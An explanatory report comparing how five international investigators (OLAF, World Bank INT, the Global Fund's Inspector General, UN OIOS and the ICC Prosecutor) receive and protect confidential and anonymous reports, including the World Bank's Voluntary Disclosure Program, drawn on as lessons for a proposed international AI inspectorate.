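# Confidential reporting channels at international investigative bodies

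## Five international investigators and what they promise people who report

A confidential reporting channel lets people tell an investigator about suspected wrongdoing while limiting who learns that they were the source. Companies, governments and international organisations all run such channels. Investigators at international organisations often work in countries where they have no police powers and where people who help them may lose their jobs or face worse.

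Five of these investigators have run channels for two decades or more. OLAF, the European Anti-Fraud Office, has protected the European Union's budget since 1999. The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) looks for corruption in projects the bank finances; its predecessor dates from April 2001, according to the bank's *Annual Reports* page. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has an Office of the Inspector General, which had 52 full-time staff at the end of 2025. The United Nations has the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the General Assembly created in 1994. The Office of the Prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague investigates and prosecutes individuals for genocide, war crimes and other mass atrocities.

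These five are worth studying for anyone designing an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check whether states and AI developers keep to an agreement on AI. A developer could train a forbidden system under a false description, or delete a worrying test result, and an inspector outside the building might not notice. Engineers, data-centre technicians and contractors would know, but they would work for a company or ministry that the inspectorate does not run, under laws it did not write. INT's investigators are in roughly the same position when they ask an accountant at a construction firm about a bribe.

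### What each body can do

| Body | Whom it may investigate | What it can compel | To whom it answers | What can follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | EU staff and office-holders; firms and people who handle EU money or owe it | Access to files and premises in EU institutions; inspections of firms, with national help | Reports to the EU institutions; a Supervisory Committee monitors it | Recommendations to EU bodies and national authorities |
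| World Bank INT | Firms, charities and individuals on bank projects; bank staff and vendors | Audits under contract; cooperation from staff | The bank's President, under the Board's Audit Committee | A sanctions case, staff discipline, or a referral to national authorities |
| Global Fund Inspector General | Grant recipients, suppliers and Fund staff | Cooperation and records under grant agreements and codes of conduct | The Board, through its Audit and Finance Committee | A report, corrective action by management, and claims for repayment |
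| UN OIOS | UN staff and others who handle UN resources | Answers and records from UN staff | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly | Discipline by UN managers, or a referral |
| ICC Prosecutor | Individuals suspected of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or aggression | Nothing alone: judges issue warrants and member states must carry them out | Judges, on legal steps; member states elect the Prosecutor and set the budget | Charges and, if judges confirm them, a trial |

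OLAF's powers of compulsion are strongest inside EU institutions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), which governs OLAF, gives its investigators immediate and unannounced access to the institutions' premises and data. They can copy documents or take custody of them, and can inspect a private phone to the extent that its owner uses it for work. Companies must cooperate with OLAF's inspections, but if one refuses access, OLAF must ask the national authorities for help, and those authorities may first need a judge's permission. Outside the EU, OLAF needs a cooperation agreement or some other legal instrument before it can inspect anything.

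INT's power over a company comes from a contract rather than a statute. Firms that take the bank's money accept its right to inspect their books. *Practical Tips for Responding to a World Bank Investigation* (2020), by the law firm Covington, warns clients that INT often makes first contact through a letter invoking this right, and that they should not treat the letter as routine. INT cannot raid a firm that ignores it, but it can accuse the firm of obstruction, one of the five practices the bank punishes, along with fraud, corruption, collusion and coercion. The Global Fund has similar leverage over the organisations that spend its grants. OIOS can require answers from UN staff, whose terms of employment oblige them to cooperate, but not from members of the public.

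All of this makes people who volunteer information valuable. INT's investigations "rely heavily on the information that we receive", according to the World Bank's *Why should I report a concern?* page.

Someone thinking of reporting a senior official will also want to know who the investigator answers to. INT reports directly to the bank's President, according to the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* page. OIOS is operationally independent but assists the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025). The Global Fund's Inspector General reports to the Board rather than to management. The office stated in the Global Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that nobody had interfered with its work that year, but outsiders have little way to check this.

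OLAF has the most elaborate arrangement, probably because it is part of the European Commission and may have to investigate the Commission's own members. Its Director-General serves a single seven-year term, may not take instructions on investigations, and can take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice over a threat to that independence. Five outside members sit on the Supervisory Committee. A Controller of procedural guarantees hears complaints about how OLAF conducts a case, but only from the people under investigation. The regulation gives informants no equivalent route, though they can complain to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU administration in general.

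### Administrative and criminal investigations

Four of the five conduct administrative investigations, which establish whether someone broke an organisation's rules or the terms of its funding. These investigations end in a recommendation or a sanction, not a prison sentence.

OLAF can recommend action but, according to its Supervisory Committee, has no power to impose penalties. It was therefore up to other authorities to collect the €597 million that OLAF recommended for recovery in 2025.

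The World Bank goes further and punishes firms itself, though INT does not decide the punishment. *The World Bank Group* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the process. INT submits its evidence to a separate Office of Suspension and Debarment, which can send a weak case back or suspend the firm temporarily while the case runs. If the firm contests the result, the Sanctions Board reviews the case afresh. The usual penalty is debarment, which excludes the firm from contracts the bank finances until the firm meets conditions such as having a working compliance programme. Other development banks can then exclude the same firm. When the suspect works for the bank, the vice president for human resources decides, and INT makes no recommendation on discipline.

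The ICC Prosecutor conducts criminal investigations, which can lead to a public trial and a long prison sentence. To convict, the ICC's judges must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. INT applies a much lower standard and, according to the World Bank's *External Investigations* page, treats an allegation as substantiated once the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not.

The rights of the accused also differ, even among the administrative bodies. A suspect before the ICC may stay silent. A person interviewed by OLAF may also do so, at least where an answer would be self-incriminating. World Bank employees must answer INT's questions, and the World Bank's *Guide to the Staff Rule 8.01 Investigative Process* (2016) treats a refusal as possible misconduct in itself.

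An administrative case can turn into a criminal one. OLAF must tell the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, about any conduct within that office's remit. If the prosecutors open a case, OLAF generally has to drop its own inquiry into the same facts, unless its inquiry supports theirs or runs alongside it. Courts in EU member states can admit OLAF's reports as evidence. INT refers findings to national authorities when it has reason to think someone broke a country's laws. Information that someone gave to help settle a question about a contract may therefore end up in court, where a defendant will want to know who supplied it.

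### Anonymous and confidential reports

Suppose a bookkeeper at a road-building company notices that her employer is billing a World Bank project for gravel that never arrived. She could send INT copies of the invoices in an unsigned letter, which would be an anonymous report because even INT would not know who wrote it. She could instead give her name and ask INT not to disclose it. That would be a confidential report, meaning that the investigators would know who she is and promise to limit who else finds out.

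An unsigned letter keeps anyone at INT from leaking her name, because nobody there knows it. But it will not protect her much if only two people at the company ever saw those invoices, since her employer could work out who wrote it. INT also cannot write back to ask which deliveries were false or to warn her that her employer has grown suspicious.

Investigators treat anonymous reports differently. OLAF's Director-General may open an investigation on anonymous information if it raises a sufficient suspicion. INT's guide to cases against bank staff is more restrictive. An anonymous allegation can start a preliminary inquiry, but INT must corroborate it independently before going further, and it will not go on a "fishing expedition" over a vague claim when it cannot question the person who made it.

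A two-way anonymous channel, through which investigators can question a reporter without learning who the reporter is, removes part of this difficulty. OLAF has a purpose-built one, the Fraud Notification System. INT relies on ordinary email instead, and the guide tells staff who want anonymity to write from a personal account under an invented name. According to its current public page, the bank accepts anonymous reports but asks for at least one reliable way to reach the sender, preferably email. This advice is sensible, but it leaves reporters to handle the technical side of staying anonymous themselves.

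People who give their names rely on a promise of confidentiality. The Global Fund makes the simplest one to anyone who contacts its Inspector General: "we will keep your identity confidential." INT makes a nearly as firm promise on its public page that it will not disclose information that may identify a person who asks to be a confidential witness.

The staff guide explains what happens when such a promise conflicts with the rights of the accused. An employee whom INT finds to have committed misconduct may read and answer all the evidence sent to the decision-maker. If a witness's testimony matters to the finding, that evidence includes the interview transcript, and the accused sees who the witness is. INT prefers to prove the case from documents, since payment records and emails can often be enough without a witness. If they are not, INT may ask the witness to reconsider. If the witness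 still insists on secrecy, INT will not use the testimony and may have to close the case.

So INT will drop a case if it has to in order to keep the promise. The guide describes a similar approach to retaliation, which means harming someone, or threatening to, because they reported something or cooperated with an investigation. If INT sees no other way to protect a staff member from retaliation, it may choose not to pursue the allegation. This policy is honest and protects staff, but it also gives a guilty manager a reason to frighten every potential witness.

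A criminal court can promise less confidentiality because the accused has a right to question the evidence. ICC judges can hide a witness's name and face from the public, but the defence will usually learn who the witness is before the trial.

### Who reports, and whom the rules protect

Most people who report are the organisation's own staff, contractors and their employees, people who work for grant recipients, victims, or bystanders. The law treats these five groups very unequally.

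These bodies promise the most to staff. World Bank employees have a duty to report suspected fraud or corruption, and a colleague who retaliates against them for it faces disciplinary proceedings. Their whistleblowing rule is Staff Rule 8.02, which the World Bank's *Policy Documents* page describes in terms of the rights and responsibilities of staff. They can also appeal to an administrative tribunal. When the General Assembly created the UN's OIOS, it asked for procedures to give staff members confidential access to the new office and protection against repercussions. OLAF must tell an EU official who reports a suspected fraud whether it will open a case. Other informants have a right only to be told that an investigation has closed, and OLAF can withhold even that for reasons of confidentiality.

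The bookkeeper, who works for a contractor, is much worse off. An older version of the World Bank's staff rules makes it misconduct for staff to retaliate against "any person who provides information", so on paper she is protected from the bank's project manager. But she has far more to fear from her boss, who is not on the bank's staff. The bank can debar the company but cannot order it to give her back her job.

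Some organisations have tried to protect people outside their own staff. IDB Invest's *Staff Rule 29 Whistleblower Reporting and Protection* (2025), from the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, protects employees and "other parties" who report. Its definition of an external party includes firms that do business with the bank or hope to, and those firms' employees. But even a broad staff rule does not change the employment law that applies to a road builder in another country.

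The regulation governing OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of fraud against the EU budget. The directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches they learn of through their work, including those who work for contractors and suppliers. A bookkeeper in Portugal who was dismissed for reporting such fraud could therefore take her employer to a national court. A bookkeeper outside the EU who reported the theft of the same money would have to rely on local law, which might not offer similar protection.

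People who work for grant recipients face the same problem as contractors, but it can be worse because their employer may be a government. A health ministry clerk who tells the Global Fund about stolen medicines is accusing an employer that may also control the police. The Fund can threaten to stop funding the ministry, but doing so would also hurt the ministry's patients.

Victims and bystanders often have no employment relationship for a whistleblower law to protect. The World Bank directs communities affected by its projects to a separate Grievance Redress Service. It also requires contractors to prevent reprisals as part of the complaint mechanisms they run on site, according to its statement of commitments on the subject. A villager who complains about a foreman may therefore depend on the foreman's employer for protection.

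The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), obliges the Court to protect the safety, dignity and privacy of victims and witnesses. In the worst cases, the Court can move a witness to another country. These measures are for people whom the proceedings put at risk. Anyone may send information to the Prosecutor, who must protect its confidentiality, but someone who does so and never becomes a witness should not expect relocation.

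## How reports arrive: web forms, hotlines and OLAF's anonymous mailbox

Before 2010, people could tip off OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, by freephone or email. OLAF investigated anonymous tips too. However, its staff could not ask the senders to clarify them, and they screened anonymous tips more strictly before deciding whether to act, according to OLAF's 2010 press release *New system to report corruption and fraud anonymously*. OLAF explained the extra scrutiny as a precaution against abuse. It probably also made OLAF less likely to act on an honest but unclear report if its author was too frightened to sign it.

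Nicholas Ilett, then OLAF's acting Director-General, said that EU civil servants were sometimes wary of approaching the office directly, despite their legal guarantees. OLAF responded by opening a website, the Fraud Notification System, on 1 March 2010. The office compared it to a "blind" letterbox where informants and OLAF could leave messages for each other. OLAF promised informants "absolute anonymity" and said that nobody inside or outside the office could discover who they were.

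### From questionnaire to conversation

OLAF's Fraud Notification System page has two buttons, "Questionnaire" and "Logon". A new visitor clicks "Questionnaire", answers set questions and describes the suspected fraud in a free-text field. The original design also let visitors attach a file. The visitor can then send the report and leave, or register for further contact.

The office explained registration in OLAF's *Notification for Prior Checking* (2007), a filing it made to the EU's data protection supervisor before the launch. The system generates a username and the visitor chooses a password. Only the visitor knows them, because the system stores neither. (The filing does not explain how a server checks a password it has not stored. It may keep a scrambled version, as many websites do.)

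An investigator who wants to know more can then activate the mailbox and leave questions in it. The informant returns to the site, clicks "Logon", and reads and answers them. The investigator can also close the mailbox. OLAF cannot alert informants who have given no address that a question is waiting, so they have to remember to check.

If the bookkeeper who noticed the missing gravel had been working on an EU-funded road, an investigator could have used the mailbox to ask her who signed for the deliveries, and she could have replied. OLAF expected such exchanges to help investigators judge whether an anonymous report was credible. That is plausible, since someone who had invented a fraud would have to keep inventing details to answer the questions. But OLAF had little evidence at launch. Several tips had arrived during a test phase, and some of them had led to further investigation.

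Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, reviewed the plan in the *Opinion on a notification for Prior Checking* (2007). He found no reason to expect a breach of data protection law, provided OLAF followed some recommendations. One was that investigators should avoid questions that would lead informants to disclose irrelevant information. Hustinx wanted to keep personal data to a minimum, but the advice also protects anonymity, because extra details make an informant easier to identify.

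### Who reads the messages

Several people at OLAF may read an anonymous report. According to the system's current privacy notice, administrative staff in OLAF's Quality Assurance Team record every message. Staff called selectors analyse some of them, and investigators take some further. If a report falls outside OLAF's remit, is too weak to justify a case or does not fit the office's priorities, the office may also pass it to other EU bodies or to national anti-fraud authorities.

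OLAF records the date and time of each message, the language the sender chose and whatever the sender wrote. If the sender registered, OLAF also records any later correspondence with them. It keeps all this on a dedicated server and may use it as intelligence or evidence. Personal data can stay in OLAF's files for up to 15 years after the office dismisses a report or closes the resulting case. Staff delete "improper and pointless" messages immediately.

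The original plan relied more on software. The system would recognise the language of a report and send it to a review officer who could read it. That officer would forward anything relevant to a head of unit, who would choose an investigator. Software would also flag messages resembling ones OLAF had previously judged irrelevant. In its July 2007 filing, OLAF described this filter as deleting messages automatically. By December, according to the EDPS, the filter put them in a folder where a review officer could still retrieve them. This is much safer, since a frightened person in a hurry may well write something that looks like junk. OLAF now states that it does not use data from the system for automated decisions.

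### What the mailbox does not hide

OLAF's promise of anonymity covers what OLAF and others can learn from the system, but it cannot cover what informants reveal about themselves. OLAF acknowledges in its privacy notice that a message may include the sender's personal data, and it does not describe any step that removes this data. Attachments such as the bookkeeper's invoices could also identify the sender, however well OLAF has encrypted the server.

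Even the few facts that OLAF records automatically could help identify the sender in a small organisation. A report in Maltese about a project with a dozen staff may have few possible authors. The EDPS's opinion also lists the sender's country of origin among the recorded data, which would be more revealing, but this may be a mistake. Hustinx reused much of the reasoning from an earlier review of OLAF's freephone line, and one passage about the website mentions "the time of the voice message". OLAF's filing and its current notice list language instead of country.

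The sender's computer and network are also outside OLAF's control. The International Criminal Court is unusually clear about this limit on its own submissions site. Its guidance says that encryption protects a sender's information and identity "while it travels to the Court", which does not cover anything the sender's own device or office network records. The EDPS's opinion does not settle how secure OLAF's side is, because Hustinx dealt with security in a separate opinion, which reached positive conclusions.

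According to the 2007 filing, OLAF's administrator can recover an investigator's password, but the system has no copy of an informant's. An informant who loses the username or password can no longer open the mailbox, and would presumably have to fill in a new questionnaire and explain which earlier report it relates to.

People whom an informant accuses can ask to see the data OLAF holds about them, with some exceptions. Hustinx recommended that OLAF remove informants' details before granting such a request, and refuse it if even the edited version might identify the informant. OLAF's policy at the time was to try to keep informants' identities confidential only until a case reached national judicial authorities.

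Informants can also lose their anonymity by choosing the wrong form. OLAF's *Privacy Notice for Selections* (2018) lists the anonymous mailbox and a separate web form that collects a name and email address. People could also write by email or post, or speak to an OLAF official, who was supposed to make a note of the conversation.

### The other four bodies' channels

None of the other four bodies appears to run its own anonymous mailbox. The Global Fund has something similar, but an outside company manages it.

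| Body | Languages | Are anonymous reports accepted? | Can investigators question an anonymous reporter? | Who operates the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | Site launched in English, French, German and Dutch; reports in any EU language | Yes | Yes, through the mailbox | OLAF |
| Global Fund | English, French, Russian and Spanish | Yes | Yes, if the reporter returns with a personal identification number | An independent company for the online form |
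| World Bank | Not stated in its guidance | Yes, but it asks for a way to make contact | Yes, by email or phone | INT |
| UN OIOS | Not stated in its guidance | Yes | It describes no special system | OIOS Investigations Division |
| ICC Prosecutor | English-only site in 2023; English or French advised for submissions | Yes, through OTPLink | It describes no special system | Prosecutor's office, with Microsoft, Accenture and Avanade as partners |

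According to the Global Fund's *Report Fraud & Abuse* page, anyone who completes the online form receives a personal identification number that lets them check for updates and lets the Fund ask follow-up questions. The company that manages the form does not give reporters' personal information to the Inspector General. People who distrust the Fund may prefer this, although it requires them to trust the company.

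The Fund does not name the company on that page. An undated guide, DevelopingNGO's *OIG audits and reports*, identifies it as Navex and mentions a phone line and support in 21 languages. The Global Fund's 2025 annual report, the safer source, lists only four languages, so the guide may be out of date or describe what the company can offer in general.

The Global Fund's reporting form is at ispeakoutnow.org, which is also a training site with case studies, animated videos and quizzes about fraud and abuse. The training material may give employees of grant recipients an innocent reason to visit. The Fund asks reporters what happened, where and when, who was involved and who else knows. The last answer could lead investigators to witnesses and show them how easily a suspect might guess the source. Anonymous reports need enough detail for investigators to verify them independently. If investigators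 cannot reach the reporter to fill a gap, they may have to drop the matter.

The World Bank's form gives each report a reference number. People who register can log in later to add information, according to the bank's *What happens when I submit a complaint to INT* page. The login resembles OLAF's, except that the bank replies by email, so the reporter has to use an address that doesn't identify them.

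One World Bank page promises confidentiality to everyone who reports, but another limits it to people who ask to be confidential witnesses. Anyone who wants confidentiality should therefore ask for it when reporting.

The bank says the form is on a secure website that INT manages. In a fact sheet, NL4WorldBank (2018), a Dutch liaison team at the bank, linked to the form on a portal that Microsoft hosted. Both can be true, because INT can manage a site on someone else's servers, but reporters can't tell from the bank's description whose computers hold the form.

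OIOS, the UN's internal investigator, takes reports through a 24-hour phone number, an online form and a postal address in New York. According to its *How we investigate* page, its Investigations Division runs these channels itself and protects the confidentiality of people who report in good faith, even if the investigation doesn't substantiate their reports. Deliberately false complaints count as misconduct. OIOS asks people on its *Contact Us* page not to send reports of misconduct to its general email address.

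UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, directs people to the OIOS hotline. It says they may leave contact details or stay anonymous, but that anonymous allegations are often more difficult. OIOS mentions no identification number or mailbox for following up with anonymous reporters. An anonymous caller could answer questions during the call, but OIOS would have no way to ask more afterwards unless the caller rang back.

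### OTPLink

Since 24 May 2023, the public has been able to send information to the ICC Prosecutor through OTPLink, a website that replaced several older systems. Karim Khan, the Prosecutor who launched it, described it in an ICC statement as a secure way to submit potential evidence from any device with a web browser. The software records how the Court receives and handles each file, so prosecutors can later show that nobody has tampered with the file.

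Users can submit material anonymously or give their names, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int’l Criminal Court*, an article on the launch. They can enter the date of an incident, mark its location on a map and upload up to 1,000 files, with a total limit of nearly four gigabytes. These details help investigators, but an exact time and place, together with original videos, may also reveal who filmed them.

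OTPLink received 10,528 submissions between May and October 2023 and 74,803 in the following twelve months (Thorne, *Artificial Sanctions*, 2025). The later figure is about 200 a day, with more than five files in each submission on average. Only around half of the submissions concerned a situation that the Prosecutor was already examining or investigating. The office uses machine learning to help its staff process the material. Even if OTPLink had a mailbox like OLAF's, the office could hardly correspond with every sender.

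Thorne describes separate portals for anonymous users and for "authenticated" ones such as governments. Anonymity seems to be limited for groups, since the Prosecutor's office said that people could submit information collectively or through an organisation only if there was "an identifiable sender", according to Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes*. The office informs senders when it decides not to proceed, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *How to file a communication to the ICC-Prosecutor* page. It probably cannot do this for people who leave no contact details.

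The lack of dialogue is a bigger handicap for the ICC than it would be for OIOS, because hostile governments have reasons to send it false material. An article in Just Security warned that a state could use the site for a disinformation campaign, for instance by digitally swapping one army's uniforms for another's. An investigator who could question the sender would have one more way to detect the deception.

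Many witnesses will struggle to use OTPLink. In 2023 its interface was only in English, whereas an earlier ICC form for Afghanistan had been in Dari and Pashto. The Coalition for the ICC advises people to write in English or French or, if they can't, in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. The Office of the Prosecutor may attempt an informal translation from other languages. The alternative to the website is to send a letter to The Hague, which doesn't help people who cannot write.

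The site also refuses connections from devices and browsers that lack modern encryption. This protects people who can connect, but it shuts out some witnesses with old phones, which are probably more common in poor or war-damaged places. The ICC warns that a firewall, a network's rules or a VPN may block the connection too. A cautious witness might well be using a VPN, because it hides which sites a person visits from the local network.

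The Prosecutor's office also depends on outside companies. Microsoft, Accenture and Avanade, a joint venture of the other two, helped it design and build the infrastructure and add security measures, according to the ICC's *OTP Annual Report 2023* (2023). The office said the partnership protected its independence and the confidentiality of its work. Hackers attacked the Court's systems in September 2023, four months after OTPLink opened, and the office reported that the Court's technicians and the Dutch authorities had handled the attack effectively.

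American sanctions created a different risk in February 2025, when President Trump imposed them on Khan over the Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. US companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person. Thorne recounts that Court staff said shortly before the order that they kept essentially all their evidence in the cloud and that losing Microsoft's service would paralyse investigations. The Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped serving the Court, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

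When that article appeared in 2026, the sanctions covered eleven people but not the Court as an institution, and US technology companies were still working with it. The documented danger is that the Prosecutor could lose access to what witnesses have sent. None of these accounts reports that the sanctions caused an informant's name to leak. An AI inspectorate would have a further problem with such a supplier, because Microsoft and other large cloud companies also develop AI and might themselves be under inspection. The ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Thorne told Justice Info that it was unclear how far the wider move away from Microsoft had got.

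## The World Bank's terms for firms that report their own misconduct

On 1 August 2006 the World Bank announced the Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP), which lets a firm that has paid bribes or committed fraud on bank projects avoid punishment if it confesses everything and reforms. INT, then called the Department of Institutional Integrity, ran the program. The bank hoped to learn how corrupt schemes worked from the companies that had taken part in them.

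Firms, charities and individuals could all apply unless the bank was already investigating them (World Bank, 2006). The terms were the same for everyone and were not negotiable.

### What a firm has to do

The World Bank's *Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) Terms & Conditions*, dated 16 August 2006, set out the steps:

1. The firm signs, and from that day it must commit no further misconduct on bank projects. It must also tell the bank about any misconduct by other firms that it learns of.
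2. Within 30 days it lists its bank-financed contracts from the previous five years, including those it only competed for. The bank has 30 days to amend the list.
3. The firm then has 60 days to mark each contract as tainted or untainted. The bank has 90 days to check the answers and can investigate the supposedly clean contracts at its own expense.
4. The firm investigates the tainted contracts at its own expense, under a plan the bank has accepted and normally within six months. It must hand over the evidence and identify the people involved.
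5. The bank spends up to a year verifying the firm's report. It starts with no more than 30% of the tainted contracts and looks at others if the first batch does not satisfy it. The firm pays the bank's external costs.
6. The firm hires an outside compliance monitor for three annual reviews.
7. The terms lapse two years after the last review, provided the firm has stayed clean.

The process lasts about seven years if every step takes the full time allowed. During this time, the firm must run a compliance programme (internal rules and checks against corruption) and make any reasonable changes the bank asks for.

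The firm pays the monitor, which is a weakness, but the terms do much to limit it. The firm cannot choose a monitor who has worked for it before, give the monitor other work until two years after the job ends, or dismiss the monitor without the bank's consent. The monitor sends reports to the bank and the firm at the same time. The bank can order unannounced visits if it has reason to suspect new misconduct.

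These are the original terms. By 2012 the bank's Board had endorsed changes that gave INT information sooner and made firms start their compliance programmes earlier, according to the World Bank's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). A firm joining today would therefore probably face a different timetable.

### What the bank promises in return

The World Bank agrees not to sanction the firm for past misconduct that it discloses. The bank keeps any remedies it has under its contracts, and its promise does not bind national prosecutors. In October 2009 the bank mentioned that Britain's Serious Fraud Office had also investigated one applicant to the programme for corruption (World Bank 2009). It did not name the company, but this detail considerably narrowed the range of firms it could be.

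Under the terms, only INT, the bank's President and the two sides' lawyers should know that a firm has joined. There are exceptions, such as when a law requires disclosure. INT can use the firm's information more widely, including by passing it to governments, but must make its "best efforts" to prevent anyone from identifying the firm or its employees as the source. It should give the firm 14 days' notice before telling a government, if practicable.

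The terms are less favorable to the firm's employees. They must cooperate with the bank's investigators, but the terms state that the bank cannot offer them witness protection. A site manager who admits delivering a bribe therefore depends on INT's ability to keep the admission confidential.

A firm that breaks one of the main terms, such as by hiding evidence, falsely implicating someone or paying another bribe, faces a mandatory ten-year debarment, which the bank can publish. The firm has 30 days to explain itself, and the bank's sanctions body makes the final decision. The firm is exempt if an employee deliberately broke company policy for personal gain and hid it from management, as long as the firm reports the matter and deals with it properly. Otherwise, a bribe paid during the programme can trigger the penalty even if it comes to light after the terms have lapsed.

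### Settling after INT has found out

A firm that the World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) is already investigating can try to negotiate a settlement. According to a 2011 World Bank information note, the two sides can settle at any point before the Sanctions Board decides the case. The bank's General Counsel must clear the settlement, and the official who handles suspensions checks that the penalty broadly fits the bank's guidelines. The bank then publishes the firm's name and the sanction.

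The World Bank sanctioned 850 firms and individuals over public-sector projects between fiscal years 2007 and 2025, 263 of them through settlements, according to its *Sanctions System Data Companion*. Mayer Brown's summary reports that INT submitted 20 settlements for review in fiscal 2025, up from 14 the year before, although another passage gives 19.

The bank sanctioned 20 parties through settlements that year. It debarred 16 of them for minimum periods of one year and three months to five years and five months. The other four received conditional non-debarment, which lets a firm keep bidding while it meets the bank's conditions. One of these, the Indian consulting arm of the health-data company IQVIA, also agreed to pay $200,000 in restitution.

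It is hard to tell how much settling shortens a firm's debarment. The median debarment in fiscal 2025 was 21 months for parties that settled and 28 months for the 12 that did not contest the bank's proposed sanction. But the averages were only about two months apart, and the two longest debarments went to firms that had settled. Serious cases may be more likely to end in settlements, which would hide some of the benefit of settling.

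The clearer advantage is the chance of avoiding debarment. *Forget Me Not*, an article on the sanctions system by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, reports that all four conditional non-debarments in fiscal 2025 and all five in fiscal 2018 came from settlements.

INT also gives credit for cooperation. The bank debarred two Nigerian companies, Viva Atlantic and Technology House, and an individual, Norman Bwuruk Didam, for two and a half years each for misconduct that included fraud and collusion. iWitness, a Nigerian news site, reported that the bank had shortened the period because they cooperated, took corrective action and chose not to bid.

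Settling can still be expensive. In 2012, two Alstom subsidiaries accepted three-year debarments over a €110,000 payment to an entity controlled by a former official connected to a Zambian hydropower project. The settlement also included about $9.5 million in restitution.

### One firm's choice

Suppose the road builder makes a profit of $4 million a year on World Bank projects and $2 million on those of other development banks, which generally enforce World Bank debarments of more than a year. Its own investigation, the bank's verification and the monitor would cost $3 million in total. (These figures are invented. They leave out the compliance programme, because a debarred firm usually has to build one too.)

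| What the firm does | What happens | Cost to the firm | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses | It keeps to the terms | $3 million | Not from the bank, in most cases |
| Discloses | It pays another bribe and gets a ten-year debarment | $63 million | Yes, if the bank publishes it |
| Stays silent | INT never finds out | Nothing | No |
| Stays silent | INT finds out and the firm gets a three-year debarment | $18 million | Yes |
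| Stays silent | INT finds out and the firm settles for 21 months | $10.5 million | Yes |

If being caught means a three-year debarment, disclosure costs less once the firm puts its chance of being caught above about 17% (3 divided by 18). If it expects to settle for 21 months, the threshold rises to about 29%. Generous settlements therefore make the VDP less attractive, since a firm can wait to see whether INT finds out and still negotiate if it does.

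The ten-year penalty also deters some firms from disclosing. Suppose the road builder's directors see a 5% chance that one of their managers will pay another bribe during the seven years. That adds $3 million to the expected cost of disclosing and raises the two thresholds to about 33% and 57%. The bank may partly want this effect, because firms that cannot control their managers are poor candidates for an amnesty, but those firms also have a lot to tell INT.

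INT opened only 65 external investigations in fiscal 2025, out of more than 4,000 complaints, so a firm with no particular reason to worry might put its chance of being caught at 5% or 10%. On these numbers, it would not report its own misconduct.

If the directors hear that their bookkeeper has been copying invoices, they might raise their estimate to 60%. Disclosing would then be cheaper, even if they expect a good settlement and worry about another bribe. So channels for individual reporters probably make the VDP work better. But the firm has to act quickly, because it can't join once INT has begun to investigate it. It might also decide that intimidating the bookkeeper would cost less than either disclosing or staying silent.

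These terms depend on the bank having a penalty that firms badly want to avoid. An AI inspectorate could offer similar terms, but a promise not to punish would give a developer little reason to report its own misconduct if it doubted the inspectorate could punish it.

### How many firms came forward

It is unclear how many firms have joined. CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program*, an undated article apparently written early in the programme, describes the number only as "healthy". In its 2012 account of the programme, the bank predicted that more firms would come forward but didn't say how many already had.

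Pascal Dubois, the programme's acting manager at the time of the article, gave more detail about what companies had confessed. They had bribed officials with cash, luxury travel, sports utility vehicles and schooling for the officials' children to win contracts, get contracts amended and get invoices paid. Dubois said the bank now had evidence where it previously had hearsay. Learning about bribes at the payment stage is especially useful because a check on the bidding alone would miss them.

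In 2012 the bank said that the faster disclosures had significantly helped important cases. It gave no examples, as expected given the promise of confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge how much INT learned that it would not have found out anyway.

The World Bank's *Bank Procedure Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) still includes the programme among its defined terms, and the bank's *Sanctions System* page still lists the 2006 terms. Under the 2023 revision, INT can ask for evidence to be withheld from an accused firm if showing it would prejudice a participant in the programme, according to Hogan Lovells' *World Bank Group updates sanctions framework for first time*. The accused firm must still be able to defend itself. None of this shows that any firm has joined recently, and most may now wait and settle.

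### Who is left unwarned

The main objection to the Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) is that it protects wrongdoers in ways that harm others. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bank anti-corruption framework* (2006) reports that Patricia Adams of Probe International, a Canadian campaign group, said the program "immunises bribers from debarment" and lets the bank cover up its own negligence or complicity. Participants can keep bidding for bank contracts while they are being monitored. A town council that considers hiring a participating firm will not find it on the bank's public list of debarred firms, and other development banks will have no debarment to enforce.

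The bank's amnesty for contractors does nothing for the taxpayers who must repay the loans. Beatrice Edwards of the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, called the programme useful but noted that countries were still repaying, with interest, loans for projects on which companies had acted corruptly.

The bank replied that confessions help it prevent future corruption. Dubois said the bank passed its findings to the government concerned, including the names of officials who took bribes, and could suspend projects if the government did nothing. In 2009 Leonard McCarthy, then head of INT, defended the programme as a way to work with companies that were willing to change. The anti-corruption group Transparency International had called for the programme, according to its *World Bank passes vital anti-corruption measures* (2006).

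This is a reasonable answer where corrupt officials are concerned, though naming them puts the firm at risk, because an official who took money from only one road builder will know who confessed. It is a weaker answer for the town council. The council may well be getting a safer contractor than average, since a monitor is watching the firm, but it has no way of knowing that the firm ever needed a monitor.

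The terms require a firm to promptly reduce or remove any imminent and substantial threat to health or safety that its misconduct poses. Failing to do so can bring the ten-year debarment. If missing gravel had left a road close to collapse, for example, the contractor would have to act, but the terms don't explicitly require it to warn road users.

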